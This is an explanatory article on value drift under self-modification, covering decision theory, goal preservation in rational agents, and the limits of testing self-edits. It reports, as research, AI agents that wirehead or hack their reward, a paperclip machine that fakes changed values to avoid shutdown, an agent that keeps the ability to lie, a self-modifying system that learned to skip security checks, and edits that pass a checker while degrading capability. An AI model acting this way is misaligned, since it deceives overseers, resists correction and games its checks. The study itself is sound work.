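# Changing one's own preferences: value drift under self-modification

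## Preferences, utility functions and the ways they can change

Value drift under self-modification occurs when a person or machine alters its own mind and ends up with ultimate aims that its earlier aims gave it no reason to adopt. The subject belongs partly to decision theory, the study of how an agent should act on its preferences, and partly to the philosophy of the person, which includes the question of which desires someone should want to have.

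The philosopher Peter Suber (2002), in *Saving Machines From Themselves*, imagines a machine that can read and rewrite its own program. It has desires, its experiences can satisfy or frustrate it, and it counts as a person by any fair test. The machine sets out to become less narcissistic and more considerate of others, but ends up wanting to advance its own ends at their expense, by violence if necessary. Suber uses a machine because editing a program is precise, whereas drugs and brain surgery are crude. He expects humans to face the same questions once their tools improve.

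The case is awkward because the finished machine judges the edit by the desires it now has, and by those desires the edit may have gone well. Suber also describes two other machines. One looks for the secret of joy and concludes that tranquillity is better than joy, a change he classifies as learning. The other tries to cure its migraines, botches the job, and afterwards cannot stop itself from bringing migraines on, although they hurt as much as before. All three machines have "changed what they want" in the ordinary sense, so distinguishing them requires more exact terms.

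### Preferences and utility functions

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another that guides choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that a preference concerns value rather than fact, belongs to a particular agent, and always compares two things. "Anna would rather spend August at the sea than at home" therefore states a preference, but "Anna likes the sea" does not, because it makes no comparison.

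Suppose Anna can spend August in the mountains, at the sea or at home, and likes them in that order. A utility function represents her preferences by giving preferred outcomes higher numbers, such as 3 for the mountains, 2 for the sea and 1 for home. The numbers 100, 7 and 0 would do equally well, because so far only their order matters. To represent how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, decision theorists use lotteries, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. A theorist could set the mountains at 1 and home at 0, then offer Anna either the sea for certain or a gamble between the mountains and home, varying the odds until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens when the mountains have a probability of 0.7, the utility of the sea is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

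A modern utility function represents only an ordering of preferences, and its zero point and unit are arbitrary. It does not measure pleasure, which is what earlier economists meant by "utility". Multiplying all of Anna's numbers by ten would change nothing she does and would not make her any happier. So nobody can decide whether a self-modification was an improvement by checking whether the numbers went up.

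A utility function of this kind can represent an ordering only if the ordering is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, of any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. People's preferences violate both conditions. Many people could not say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, and more thought might not produce an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a failure of transitivity with a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth.

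Many theorists regard such patterns as irrational. Their best-known argument is the money pump. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she prefers. If she starts with stamp A, then after three exchanges she has it back and is thirty cents poorer. The argument assumes that she would always pay some amount for the next exchange, which critics dispute. Whether or not the critics are right, the argument is about which preferences an agent should have, and actual agents such as the coffee drinker can still have different ones.

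Preferences can also depend on context. A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. This seems inconsistent until the outcomes are described more fully, since taking the last piece of fruit is a different outcome from taking one of two. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* says that the description of an outcome must include, in the economist Kenneth Arrow's phrase, "everything that matters to the agent". This creates a problem for anyone who studies changing values, because with enough redescription, almost any change of preference can pass for a constant preference among more finely described outcomes.

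Time is arguably the harder problem to resolve. Someone may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. In the standard economic model, the value of a good shrinks by the same factor, 1/(1 + r), for every day of delay, where r is a fixed discount rate, so a one-day wait should matter equally whenever it occurs. The person in this example plans to wait for the two apples but, if the pattern persists, will want the single apple when day 50 arrives, even though nobody has modified them and they have learned nothing new about apples.

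### Four changes that look alike

If someone chooses X for years and then chooses Y, an observer cannot tell from the choice alone what has changed. There are at least four possibilities.

A person's preference may change because she has learned a fact. A woman might hope to win a trip to Florida until she hears that a hurricane will arrive that week. Suppose a sunny week there is worth 10 to her, a wet week −2 and a week at home 3. While she gives sunshine a probability of 0.8, the trip is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6. Once she is certain of rain, it is worth −2, and she would rather stay at home. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model of this kind of change, news alters the probabilities of fully described possibilities but not the agent's ranking of them.

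A change of means also leaves the aim unchanged. A shopper buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may give up the toothpaste and eat less sugar instead, but she still wants healthy teeth as much as before. New information often causes this sort of change, but so can a change in what is available, such as the shop no longer stocking the brand.

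Acquiring a taste is different, because the person need not have learned anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who tires of a favourite mustard and begins to like another brand better. It uses the case to show that changing one preference does not determine the rest of the order. If someone ranked A above B and B above C, and now prefers C to A, the new order could be C, A, B or C, B, A. Anyone who edits a single preference must therefore also specify what happens to related preferences, or accept whatever the editing process does to them.

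Finally, a terminal value, something the person wants for its own sake, may have changed. Suppose a shopkeeper returns overpayments because he values honesty in itself. Ten years later, he returns them only when the customer might notice, because he now cares about his reputation instead. On most days he behaves as he did before, so his customers could trade with him for years without finding out.

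Whether tastes and terminal values really change is disputed. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changes in prices and incomes, could explain even addiction, habit and fashion. On their view, the mustard eater presumably always wanted the same thing from a meal and now gets it from a different condiment. Their argument led economists largely to abandon the study of preference change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that the approach can cover every case. Formal models in which only beliefs change have to satisfy fairly strict conditions, and appetites change with blood sugar, hormones and age. A child who outgrows a favourite game does not seem to have merely learned some fact about it. These considerations do not refute Stigler and Becker, who can always look for a deeper and more constant preference,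 but they make the search look forced.

Value drift is a change in terminal values that the earlier values did not call for. Not every change in terminal values is drift, because a person can set out to change one for reasons they already accept. If the narcissistic machine had become considerate, its terminal values would have changed as its earlier values called for. It drifted because it became violent instead. The machine that exchanged joy for tranquillity is harder to classify. If it wanted a good life and had thought that a good life consisted of joy, Suber is right to call the change learning. If it wanted joy for its own sake, it drifted, however wise the result may sound. Suber also describes series of such changes, in which a machine approves each new desire on the basis of the one before.

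We can call whoever exists after the change a "successor" without deciding whether this is still the same person. Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, hold that a person is a succession of overlapping selves, more or less closely related by memory, character and interests. Others think a single person persists throughout. Both groups can describe the considerate machine its maker hoped for and the violent one that emerged as two possible successors of the same original.

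### Desires about desires

The narcissistic machine began with a desire about its own desires. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, gave the best-known account of such desires in 1971. *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a teaching handout by Sider, defines the terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as have a drink. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire or, by extension, to be rid of one. A person's will is the desire that leads them to act. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be one's will.

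Frankfurt illustrates the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition with a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor would like to feel his patients' craving to understand them better, but he does not want to act on it, so he has a second-order desire without the matching volition. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for someone who has no second-order volitions and does not care which desires move them to act. He thought that the capacity to want to have different desires was an essential characteristic of persons and that other animals lacked it.

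The two orders can agree. A pianist may want to play and also want to go on wanting to play. They conflict in Suber's example of the alcoholic, who wants to drink but also wants to want it less. Part of her difficulty is that a human being cannot simply delete a craving and has to rely on discipline, company and the slow formation of habits.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts that desires people produce in themselves at will are genuine. His example is a car salesman who, for the sake of his job, makes himself like the useless accessories his firm sells. The firm lays him off, and the dealer offers him a car with all the accessories. He remembers how he came to like them, so he does not act on the liking. Millgram thinks the manufactured desire fails unless the salesman forgets its origin or also takes on the further commitments that come with really wanting the thing. This is a serious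 obstacle for a person who works on one desire at a time by force of will. It would be a smaller one for a being able to edit its memories and other commitments along with the desire.

Suber distinguishes deep self-modification, which alters the structures that produce desires and abilities, from shallow self-modification, which leaves them as they were. Drinking a cup of coffee is shallow because it only makes a person briefly more alert. His examples of deep changes include putting chosen memories permanently beyond recall, believing whatever one wishes to believe, and developing a second personality. He leaves open whether education and long habit count as deep, since they can entrench ways of feeling that further education cannot undo, but cannot change everything that surgery can.

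In Suber's account, how deep a self-modification goes is separate from how precise it is. Brain surgery is crude but can go deep, while reprogramming is precise and can go deep or stay shallow. A machine that can change itself precisely may still not know what to change. Suber supposes that a machine could work out fairly soon how to enlarge its own memory, but could hardly learn to make funnier jokes without much trial and error in its own code, where one misplaced parenthesis might do severe damage.

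A human alcoholic often knows roughly what to do but struggles to keep doing it. A machine with the same problem would have trouble finding which lines of code sustain its craving, but once it found them, editing them would take patience, not willpower. One might therefore expect self-modification to favour the second-order desire, so that such machines would tend to become what they wished to be.

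Suber argues that it does not. Even if the machine could install the cure by pressing a button, it would not press it if its desire to drink were stronger than its desire to quit, because the stronger desire prevails whatever its order. Suber calls a being "reform-minded" when its second-order desire is stronger than the first-order desire it opposes, and "reform-averse" when it is weaker. If a reform-averse machine felt guilty because of its weak wish to stop drinking, it might even use the same tools to delete that wish, since this would be the quickest way to relieve the guilt.

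Suber himself describes the principle as nearly a tautology, which is a fair worry. If "stronger" just means "the one that prevails", the claim that the stronger desire prevails is empty. But the principle does rule out the idea that a desire gains force merely by being about other desires. Anyone who trusts second-order desires to keep a person's values in place must also show that those desires are both strong and good. A soldier who is ashamed of his pity, for example, may sincerely want to be rid of it, and with the right tools and a strong enough wish he would succeed.

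### Three meanings of "would not have chosen"

When a person's values have changed for the worse, others often object that the person would not have chosen the result. This can mean that the earlier self rejects the result when considering it in advance, that the later self regrets it while living with it, or that the person would reject it if better informed, whatever either self actually thinks.

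Suber observes that many sane and worthy adults have become something that their younger selves "would have deplored". These adults are content, and think that when they were young they did not know what was worth wanting. Giving the younger self a veto would let earlier competent decisions govern later ones that are just as competent.

The absence of regret is only weak evidence that a change was acceptable. If someone makes you vile and also makes you like being vile, you will approve of what they did. Suber calls this retroactive consent and does not count it. When he speaks of a machine agreeing to a change, he means that it agrees beforehand.

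Appeals to better information have a long history in discussions of paternalism, which means restricting people's freedom for their own good. John Stuart Mill considered a man about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. Mill argued that stopping him does not really infringe his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. Suber reports that most people with whom he has discussed the case would also stop the man, but in order to warn him, and would let him cross afterwards if he still wished to. On Mill's reasoning an outsider may act on what the man would want, while on theirs the informed man decides for himself. Warning someone about a bridge is easy, but it is much less clear how to inform someone fully about a change in their own values, and no one can question the idealized self, the hypothetical person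 who has all the relevant knowledge and reasons without error.

One of Suber's examples, with some details added, shows that the three meanings can conflict. A Methodist becomes a Muslim. His earlier self would have refused the conversion, but his later self is glad of it. If he knew little about Islam as a Methodist and would have welcomed the change had he known more, then his better-informed self accepts what his earlier self rejects. Suppose instead that a friend persuaded him with invented testimony, and that he never finds out but would have stayed a Methodist had he known. He still has no regrets, but his better-informed self would reject the conversion. Suber holds that "deprogramming" the convert merely because the earlier Methodist would have objected is paternalistic. But he allows that fraud or duress may invalidate consent, in which case someone has to examine how the conversion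 came about, and the convert's contentment does not settle the matter.

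## Why a perfectly rational agent would keep its values

Suber's narcissistic machine set out to become considerate and became violent, so it must have misjudged its own edit. If an agent could foresee the result of every edit and always took the action with the best expected outcome, it would normally leave its terminal values alone, whatever they were.

### The argument for goal preservation

The usual illustration is Mohandas Gandhi, who rejected violence on principle. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) imagine that someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He does not want to kill people, so he will probably refuse it. *Preference stability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains the reasoning in more detail. If Gandhi took the pill, he would later want to murder people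 and would do so, and the present Gandhi regards the resulting deaths as bad.

The argument that a perfectly rational agent would keep its values has four premises. The agent ranks its options by its present preferences over outcomes. If it changes its preferences, it will later act on the new ones. It can foresee both the new preferences and how it will act on them. And those actions will lead to a worse outcome, by its present preferences, than it would have brought about unchanged. If all four premises hold, the agent ranks changing its preferences below keeping them, so an agent that picks its highest-ranked option will keep them.

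A rational agent judges a change to its values by its present preferences, even though the future Gandhi would be perfectly satisfied with his murders. In *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*, a forum discussion, a student asks whether the preferences someone has at the time of choosing deserve any special status. Another participant asks the student to imagine that someone will sneak into their house tonight and rewire their brain so that they become bent on mass murder. Nobody would respond by buying knives today, while they still look sane, to help their future self. They would warn someone. The participant concludes that people act on what they care about now. They may care whether their future desires are satisfied, but they weigh this against everything else they care about, such as other people's safety.

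Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, explain why an agent judges a change of values by the values it has now. Their example is a machine whose only goal is to produce paperclips and which considers switching to thumbtacks. It has not switched yet, so it compares the two goals by which will lead to more paperclips, and it will probably keep the old one. This reasoning implies only that the agent decides using its present values, not that those values are correct. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* adds that a pill which changes what someone thinks is right does not change what is right, so if such a pill would lead Gandhi to murder, he could not excuse the murders in advance by pointing out that he will approve of them later.

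The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008, that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In a talk on the same argument, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than failing at it. Omohundro therefore expected self-improving systems to study themselves closely before making any change, and to write out their goals explicitly so that later versions could not mistake them.

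Omohundro called goal preservation a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it. The word can mislead, because the agent need not be attached to its own values. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, prefers the term "unintended instrumental actions", meaning actions that serve some other goal. The paperclip machine guards its utility function only because a machine with another function would make fewer paperclips. If someone installed an unstoppable switch that would change its values in a year or two, it would turn to the next best way of getting paperclips. Participants in *Delayed Gratification* suggest that it might build other paperclip machines, or put money into an account that its future self could open only after making a certain number of paperclips. If all else failed, it would make as many as it could before the switch went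 off.

The argument applies equally to bad values and good ones. A contented murderer with perfect foresight would refuse a pill that made him peaceful. *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard*, a forum exchange, generalizes this to any two agents with different preferences: each ranks the other's preferences below its own and would refuse to adopt them. Yudkowsky and colleagues, who want machines with stable motives, acknowledge that a machine built with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They still think that most random changes to values would be worse than none.

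### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument and examines when it fails. At each time step in the paper's model, an agent acts in the world, chooses its utility function for the next step, and receives an observation. It can choose to keep its current function. In a parallel version, the agent instead chooses its next policy, the complete rule by which it selects actions.

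The utility function gives each step a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds these numbers up after multiplying each one by a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and no plan can be worth more.

Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in how they calculate the value of an action. In their formulas, u is the present utility function and u′ is the one the action would install, while π is the present policy and π′ is its replacement. V is the value of everything that comes later, and E is the expected value over the possible observations.

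- A hedonistic agent calculates E[u′ + γV], and judges each later step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent calculates E[u + γV] on the assumption that π will go on choosing its actions. It judges the future by its present function but overlooks what the edit will do to its conduct.
- A realistic agent calculates E[u + γV] on the assumption that π′ will choose its actions. It also judges the future by its present function, and it foresees how its successor will behave.

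Their running example is a machine that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface allows it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that it plays one game per step, receives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and wins 60 per cent of its games. A successor with the new utility function has no reason to play well, so suppose that it wins 5 per cent. Let γ be 0.9.

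If the machine never edits itself, all three agents calculate the same value, 0.6 × 10 = 6, but they value the edit differently. The hedonistic agent judges every game by the new function, which returns 1 each time, and gets 10. The ignorant agent still counts wins but expects to play as well as before, so it gets 6. The realistic agent also counts wins, but it accounts for how the edit will change its later play. It expects 0.6 from the present game, which the edit doesn't affect, and 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 from the later games, for a total of 1.05.

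| Agent | Function that judges later games | Foresees the successor's play? | Value of keeping | Value of rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | The present one | No | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | The present one | Yes | 6 | 1.05 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent accurately forecasts that its satisfaction will be 10, but the edit is worth only 1.05 by the function its designer gave it. Everitt and colleagues think that, in the worst case, such an agent would come to care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score and would be hard to stop. The ignorant agent may do itself the same damage by accident, like a Mars rover that plans its route without knowing that hitting a rock could damage its computer.

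Everitt and colleagues prove a result about each agent. The hedonistic agent achieves the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ), by always installing the function that returns 1. For the ignorant agent, exchanging one self-modification for another leaves the calculated value unchanged, so nothing in its calculations prevents a disastrous one. The theorem about the realistic agent formalizes goal preservation. If the agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, then whatever the agent observes, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by that function as those the first policy would have chosen.

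The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose an agent that has chosen optimally so far considers a successor that would respond badly to some observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so even one bad response would lower the expected total utility below what the agent could get by staying as it is. It therefore rejects that successor and picks one that responds well to every observation. The same reasoning applies to the successor's own choice, and to every later one.

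The realistic agent may still modify itself, for instance by installing faster code that behaves the same way. Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. His result holds even for ignorant agents, but it leaves open the possibility that other optimal policies modify themselves harmfully. Everitt and colleagues show that no optimal policy does so for realistic agents.

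### What the theorem leaves out

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well as measured by their original utility function, because the realistic value of an action is the expected total of that function. The theorem is more useful for what it shows about the other two designs. An agent can maximize flawlessly and still rewrite its goals if it maximizes the wrong quantity or leaves itself out of its model of the world.

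The realistic agent's safety also has limits. The theorem covers only situations the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy might behave badly in circumstances that should never arise. And an agent that will not change its utility function may still tamper with the information the function receives. The chess machine could keep its goal but hack the chess program to report victories.

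The model assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action will do to it. It also assumes what Everitt and colleagues call modification independence, which means that the agent's utility function and its expectations about what it will observe may depend on what happens in the world but not on the agent's edits to itself. Everitt and colleagues treat the restriction on expectations as mainly technical. Both restrictions matter a great deal here, because an agent can have preferences about its own preferences, and other people can respond to a change in its values.

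The theorem also does not explain how to build such an agent. In *Re: Changing the value system of FAI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could not rigorously describe how an ideal agent would rewrite its own code when that code includes the part that does the rewriting. Standard decision theory falls into an infinite regress on this problem. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a later talk, Yudkowsky says researchers have made some progress on the problem, but none that he could put simply. He asks his audience whether they could write such a program even with an arbitrarily powerful computer.

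### Changes that the old values recommend

The premise most open to counterexamples is that a successor with different values will bring about a worse outcome. On LessWrong, erratio asks whether anything could persuade Gandhi to take the pill, and imagines that only he can kill a researcher who is about to complete a disastrous AI. Gandhi's present values favour taking the pill if he wants as few people as possible to die and the pill would make him commit one murder that saves millions, but not if he cares most about never killing anyone himself. "Gandhi is against murder" is consistent with either preference, so we can't use the argument to predict his choice until someone states his preferences more exactly.

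An agent can have preferences about its own preferences, but the theorem's assumption about utility functions excludes them. Omohundro gives the deliberately strange example of an agent whose utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. This agent does best by overwriting that function. He doubts that anyone would want to build such a system, but people with comparable preferences are common. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a forum discussion, one commenter says that people are most strongly motivated when they have someone to fear and hate, and that most of the forum's readers would gladly lose this evolved trait if they could. Readers who took a pill to remove it would give up one value to serve their other values. Goal preservation therefore protects an agent's preferences as a whole, including its second-order desires, and a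 particular value is safe only if the agent on balance wants to keep it.

Omohundro also allows that an agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. Miller and colleagues describe a machine whose goal is one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once someone proves or disproves the conjecture, the machine can delete the half of its goal that no longer applies, which saves space without changing its behavior.

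Agents that value their own mental states look like a more serious exception. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. Miller and colleagues doubt that doing so changes the robot's goal. They think observers were wrong about the goal, which was always to raise the number, and the robot has found an easier way to do it.

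The same analysis applies to a person whose only terminal value is to feel content. If a pill replaced his love of chess with a love of television and left him happier, he would have lost nothing he wanted for its own sake. He would still refuse a pill that made him seek out misery. The argument therefore holds for him too, but it gives him a reason to keep only his desire for contentment, not his other attachments.

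Few people seem to want only that. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum essay, discusses a pill that would give the philosopher Richard Arneson more well-being but take away his particular attachments. The essay argues that if those attachments matter more to him than the gain, taking the pill would not be better for him. It predicts that most utilitarians would disagree and hold that, in principle, others should make him take it. The student in *Delayed Gratification* reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about cake. Giving cake to someone who likes it is better than giving it to someone who does not, so changing a person to like cake before serving it ought to be better still. By the same reasoning, the best plan would be to alter everyone until they most value whatever is going to happen anyway. The student finds this conclusion wrong but cannot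 see which step to reject. Another participant's reply suggests one: if a man wants to climb Everest, changing him to enjoy lying on a sofa does not give him what he wants, which is to reach the summit and not just to have some desire or other satisfied.

### Values that others can read

Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a further exception. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show the new function to its enemies. They might not fear a mere threat, because taking revenge would leave the agent worse off, but they may leave it alone if they can see that it wants revenge for its own sake.

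Miller and colleagues think that an agent will usually have reason to change its values only if it expects the change to serve its old values, cares how others treat it, and has values that others can at least partly observe. They argue that keeping the old values and merely behaving as the new ones would require is not always enough. In their example, a villain with a gun and a brain scanner will destroy everything the agent cares about unless the scanner shows that its values have changed.

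A machine can also gain by changing its values when the change makes its promises credible. Suppose a machine gains 10 units of utility if Alice cooperates and nothing if she does not, and it promises her a reward that would reduce its gain by 3. Once she has cooperated, the machine can give her the reward and end up with 7, or break its promise and keep 10. Alice expects it to break its promise, so she refuses to cooperate and the machine gets nothing. Now suppose the machine visibly gives itself an aversion to breaking promises, which subtracts 5 from its utility if it breaks one. Breaking the promise would leave it with 10 − 5 = 5, while keeping the promise would leave it with 7, so it will keep the promise. Alice can see this, and she cooperates. By its old utility function, the machine has gained 7 by changing its values.

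The machine may still do better if it remains able to lie. Miller and colleagues imagine it defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows that the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows that it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the surrounding fields. A machine that cannot lie will announce a strong castle, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and the machine loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the machine might lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and always raids. Suppose losing the castle counts as a loss of 100 and a raid as a loss of 10. The machine that cannot lie then loses 50 on average, and the one that might lie loses 10.

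In the oddest example, a machine built to make paperclips gains from changing its values without cooperating with anyone. If it expects to meet enemies, it could make itself hate green paperclips and let its enemies know. They would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would count as a success by its original values.

These cases fall outside the theorem because Alice and the attacker respond to the machine's values and not just to its actions. The machine's old values recommend each edit when it makes it, so the cases do not show that a rational agent is careless with its values. But after the edit, it acts on the new values. Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story about a paperclip machine that edits its values to give weight to human welfare so that its worried programmers will not turn it off. Years later it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, as its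 original values would now favour, but it no longer wants to. It searches its own code for anything its earlier self might have hidden there to switch its values back.

How much of its original values an agent would give up depends on its surroundings. If it is far more powerful than everyone else, it has little reason to please them and can keep its values intact. If it has a few strong rivals, Miller and colleagues expect it to change its values somewhat, and a more intelligent agent to make different changes. They therefore reject the strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal in any environment. In the most extreme case, many equally advanced agents compete for scarce resources, falling slightly behind is fatal, and nobody can coordinate. Each agent then gains by giving a little more weight to whatever makes it a trusted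 ally or a feared enemy, until it gives almost none to its original values.

This last scenario is speculative, and it depends on machines being able to verify each other's values. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent would do even better if it could fake the change, so its partners would want evidence that is hard to forge. Even without this scenario, an agent with perfect foresight might not keep its values if others can see them and will treat it differently as a result.

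### People, who have no stored utility function

A machine might keep its utility function in a locked file, but people have nothing comparable. Yudkowsky remarks in the MIRI talk that human beings are too inconsistent to have utility functions, and Hibbard argues that no set of rules could adequately describe human values. So it is often unclear what a person would have to protect in order to keep their values.

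In his 2006 message, Yudkowsky noted that people change what they take to be their goals when they think new thoughts or learn plain facts, and he thought a constant utility function could not capture this. As a simplified model, he proposed an agent that acts as if a partly opaque box contained the description of a calculation whose result is its utility function. The agent can investigate the box, and the goals it would state may change a good deal as it learns more. It would have no reason to resist these changes, because it is finding out what it was committed to from the start. It would still refuse a pill that replaced the contents of the box.

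A participant in *Delayed Gratification* offers a less comforting model, in which certain experiences move a person between states, each with its own utility function, and no constant calculation lies underneath. The student who began the discussion could be an example. At different times the student valued belief in God, preferred a career in neurosurgery to teaching mathematics, and valued nothing positively at all. The student now disapproves of most of what those earlier selves did, and expects to change again. If the box model is right, some of these changes may have been discoveries, and the earlier selves had no reason to prevent them. On the other model, each self had as much reason to resist the next as Gandhi has to refuse the pill. The student tends to welcome changes that come from many small experiences and to dread those imposed by an outside force, and suspects that this is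 inconsistent but can't identify how.

The simplest form of the argument applies to people because it does not require a complete utility function. To refuse the pill, Gandhi only needs to prefer fewer murders to more and to know that the pill will lead to more. Most people could meet both conditions, and most would refuse. The argument is weaker when the preference is vague or the forecast is poor, as it often is for someone deciding whether to move abroad or have a child. The theorem is harder to apply to people because it assumes that every self in the series chooses its successor optimally, and a single careless choice violates that assumption.

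People who want to protect their present aims have cruder methods than a machine would. One participant in the discussion suggests writing down what you want and why and rereading it every day, or recruiting others who will carry on if you lose interest. The same participant warns against staking money on your future conduct, because the penalty may make you do the thing but may also make you hate it, and you would then lose the aim sooner than if you had staked nothing.

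## How limited information lets values drift

The theorem about perfect agents assumes that an agent knows exactly what each edit will do to it. A real agent would have to find out, most obviously by running the edited version on sample decisions and checking whether it chooses as before. Such tests can catch many bad edits, but they cannot prove that the two versions have the same values.

### What tests leave open

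Suppose a machine values every paperclip equally, so that x paperclips have a utility of x. It rewrites the code that calculates this number, tests the new code on one, two and three paperclips, and gets the correct answers of 1, 2 and 3. But x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) gives the same answers for any number c. If c is −1, four paperclips have a utility of 4 − 6 = −2, and the machine would destroy the fourth to get back to three. A test on four paperclips would expose this function, but not x − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4). Infinitely many different functions pass any finite list of tests, because adding a function that equals zero on every tested outcome to the old function doesn't change the results.

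The difficulty remains if the number of possible outcomes is finite but large. If it takes 100 yes-or-no features to describe an outcome, there are 2^100 possible outcomes, or about 10^30. A machine that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

Most people would still guess that the paperclip function is x, and they would usually be right. But the guess depends on both the tests and what Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, call an inductive bias, a preference for some of the candidates that fit the data over others. A bias towards simple functions works well when the process under study tends to produce them. A botched edit may not, since it might change the machine's behaviour only when two unusual conditions coincide.

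Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI program rewrites another and can also rewrite its own procedure for doing so. Roesner and Kohno gave it tasks that involved self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for. The system added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Presumably nothing in those later rounds penalized skipping the check.

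A machine could also read its code instead of testing it. If its values are written as one short, explicit formula, as Omohundro recommended, comparing two versions is easy. If they depend on how the whole program behaves, no automatic method works in every case. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this by assuming a perfect checker that approves every edit that improves a program and no others. They then construct an edited program that runs the checker on itself, does badly if the checker approves it and does well if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong either way. "Improvement" can mean a higher score on almost any measure that depends only on what a program does, which would include expected utility by the old values.

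The theorem concerns the worst case, and useful checkers are still possible. A checker can avoid approving bad edits by rejecting every edit, or by approving only edits that come with a mathematical proof of improvement, though requiring proof still rejects infinitely many good edits. The theorem does not cover checks that consult a human.

Limiting each test to a fixed running time defeats the self-referring program, because it cannot run the whole checker before its time is up. But then the checker cannot detect what the program would do after the limit. In an example based on Moser and colleagues' construction, a program can solve all ten tasks on a test but takes too long over each, so it scores 0. An edit makes it fast enough at one task but unable to solve another. Five such edits raise its score from 0 to 5 while the number of tasks it can solve falls from ten to five. Every edit passes,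 although nobody designed the program to deceive the checker. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

### How often a change goes unnoticed

If a new utility function disagrees with the old one on 1 per cent of choices, a randomly chosen test has a 99 per cent chance of missing the difference. The chance that 100 independent tests all miss it is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Reducing that chance to below 5 per cent takes 299 tests, or about three million if the functions disagree on only one choice in a million.

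These figures assume that the tests are a random sample of the choices the agent will actually face. If all the tests come from ordinary days and the functions disagree only about emergencies, even a million tests will miss the difference. A tester who suspects where the edit went wrong may need only one test. The tester must also know what the old function would have chosen in each case, and the agent must behave during the test as it does elsewhere. Finally, the 1 per cent figure measures how often the functions disagree, but not how much each disagreement matters. Gandhi after the pill might disagree with his earlier self on far fewer than one choice in a hundred, and those few disagreements could still be serious.

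The chance of missing a shift also grows with the number of edits. Suppose each edit has a 2 per cent chance of causing a value shift that nobody notices. The chance that 50 edits cause none is 0.98^50, or 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 64 per cent. This assumes the risk stays at 2 per cent however many earlier edits have gone well. If it doesn't, the expected number of shifts is still 50 × 0.02 = 1, but they may come in clusters. In the extreme case, either all 50 edits cause a shift or none does, and the chance of at least one is only 2 per cent.

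*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of AI agents that work on long tasks, cites evidence that failures cluster at particular stages of a task and that signs of strain can precede them. A simple model that treats errors as independent accounts for neither pattern.

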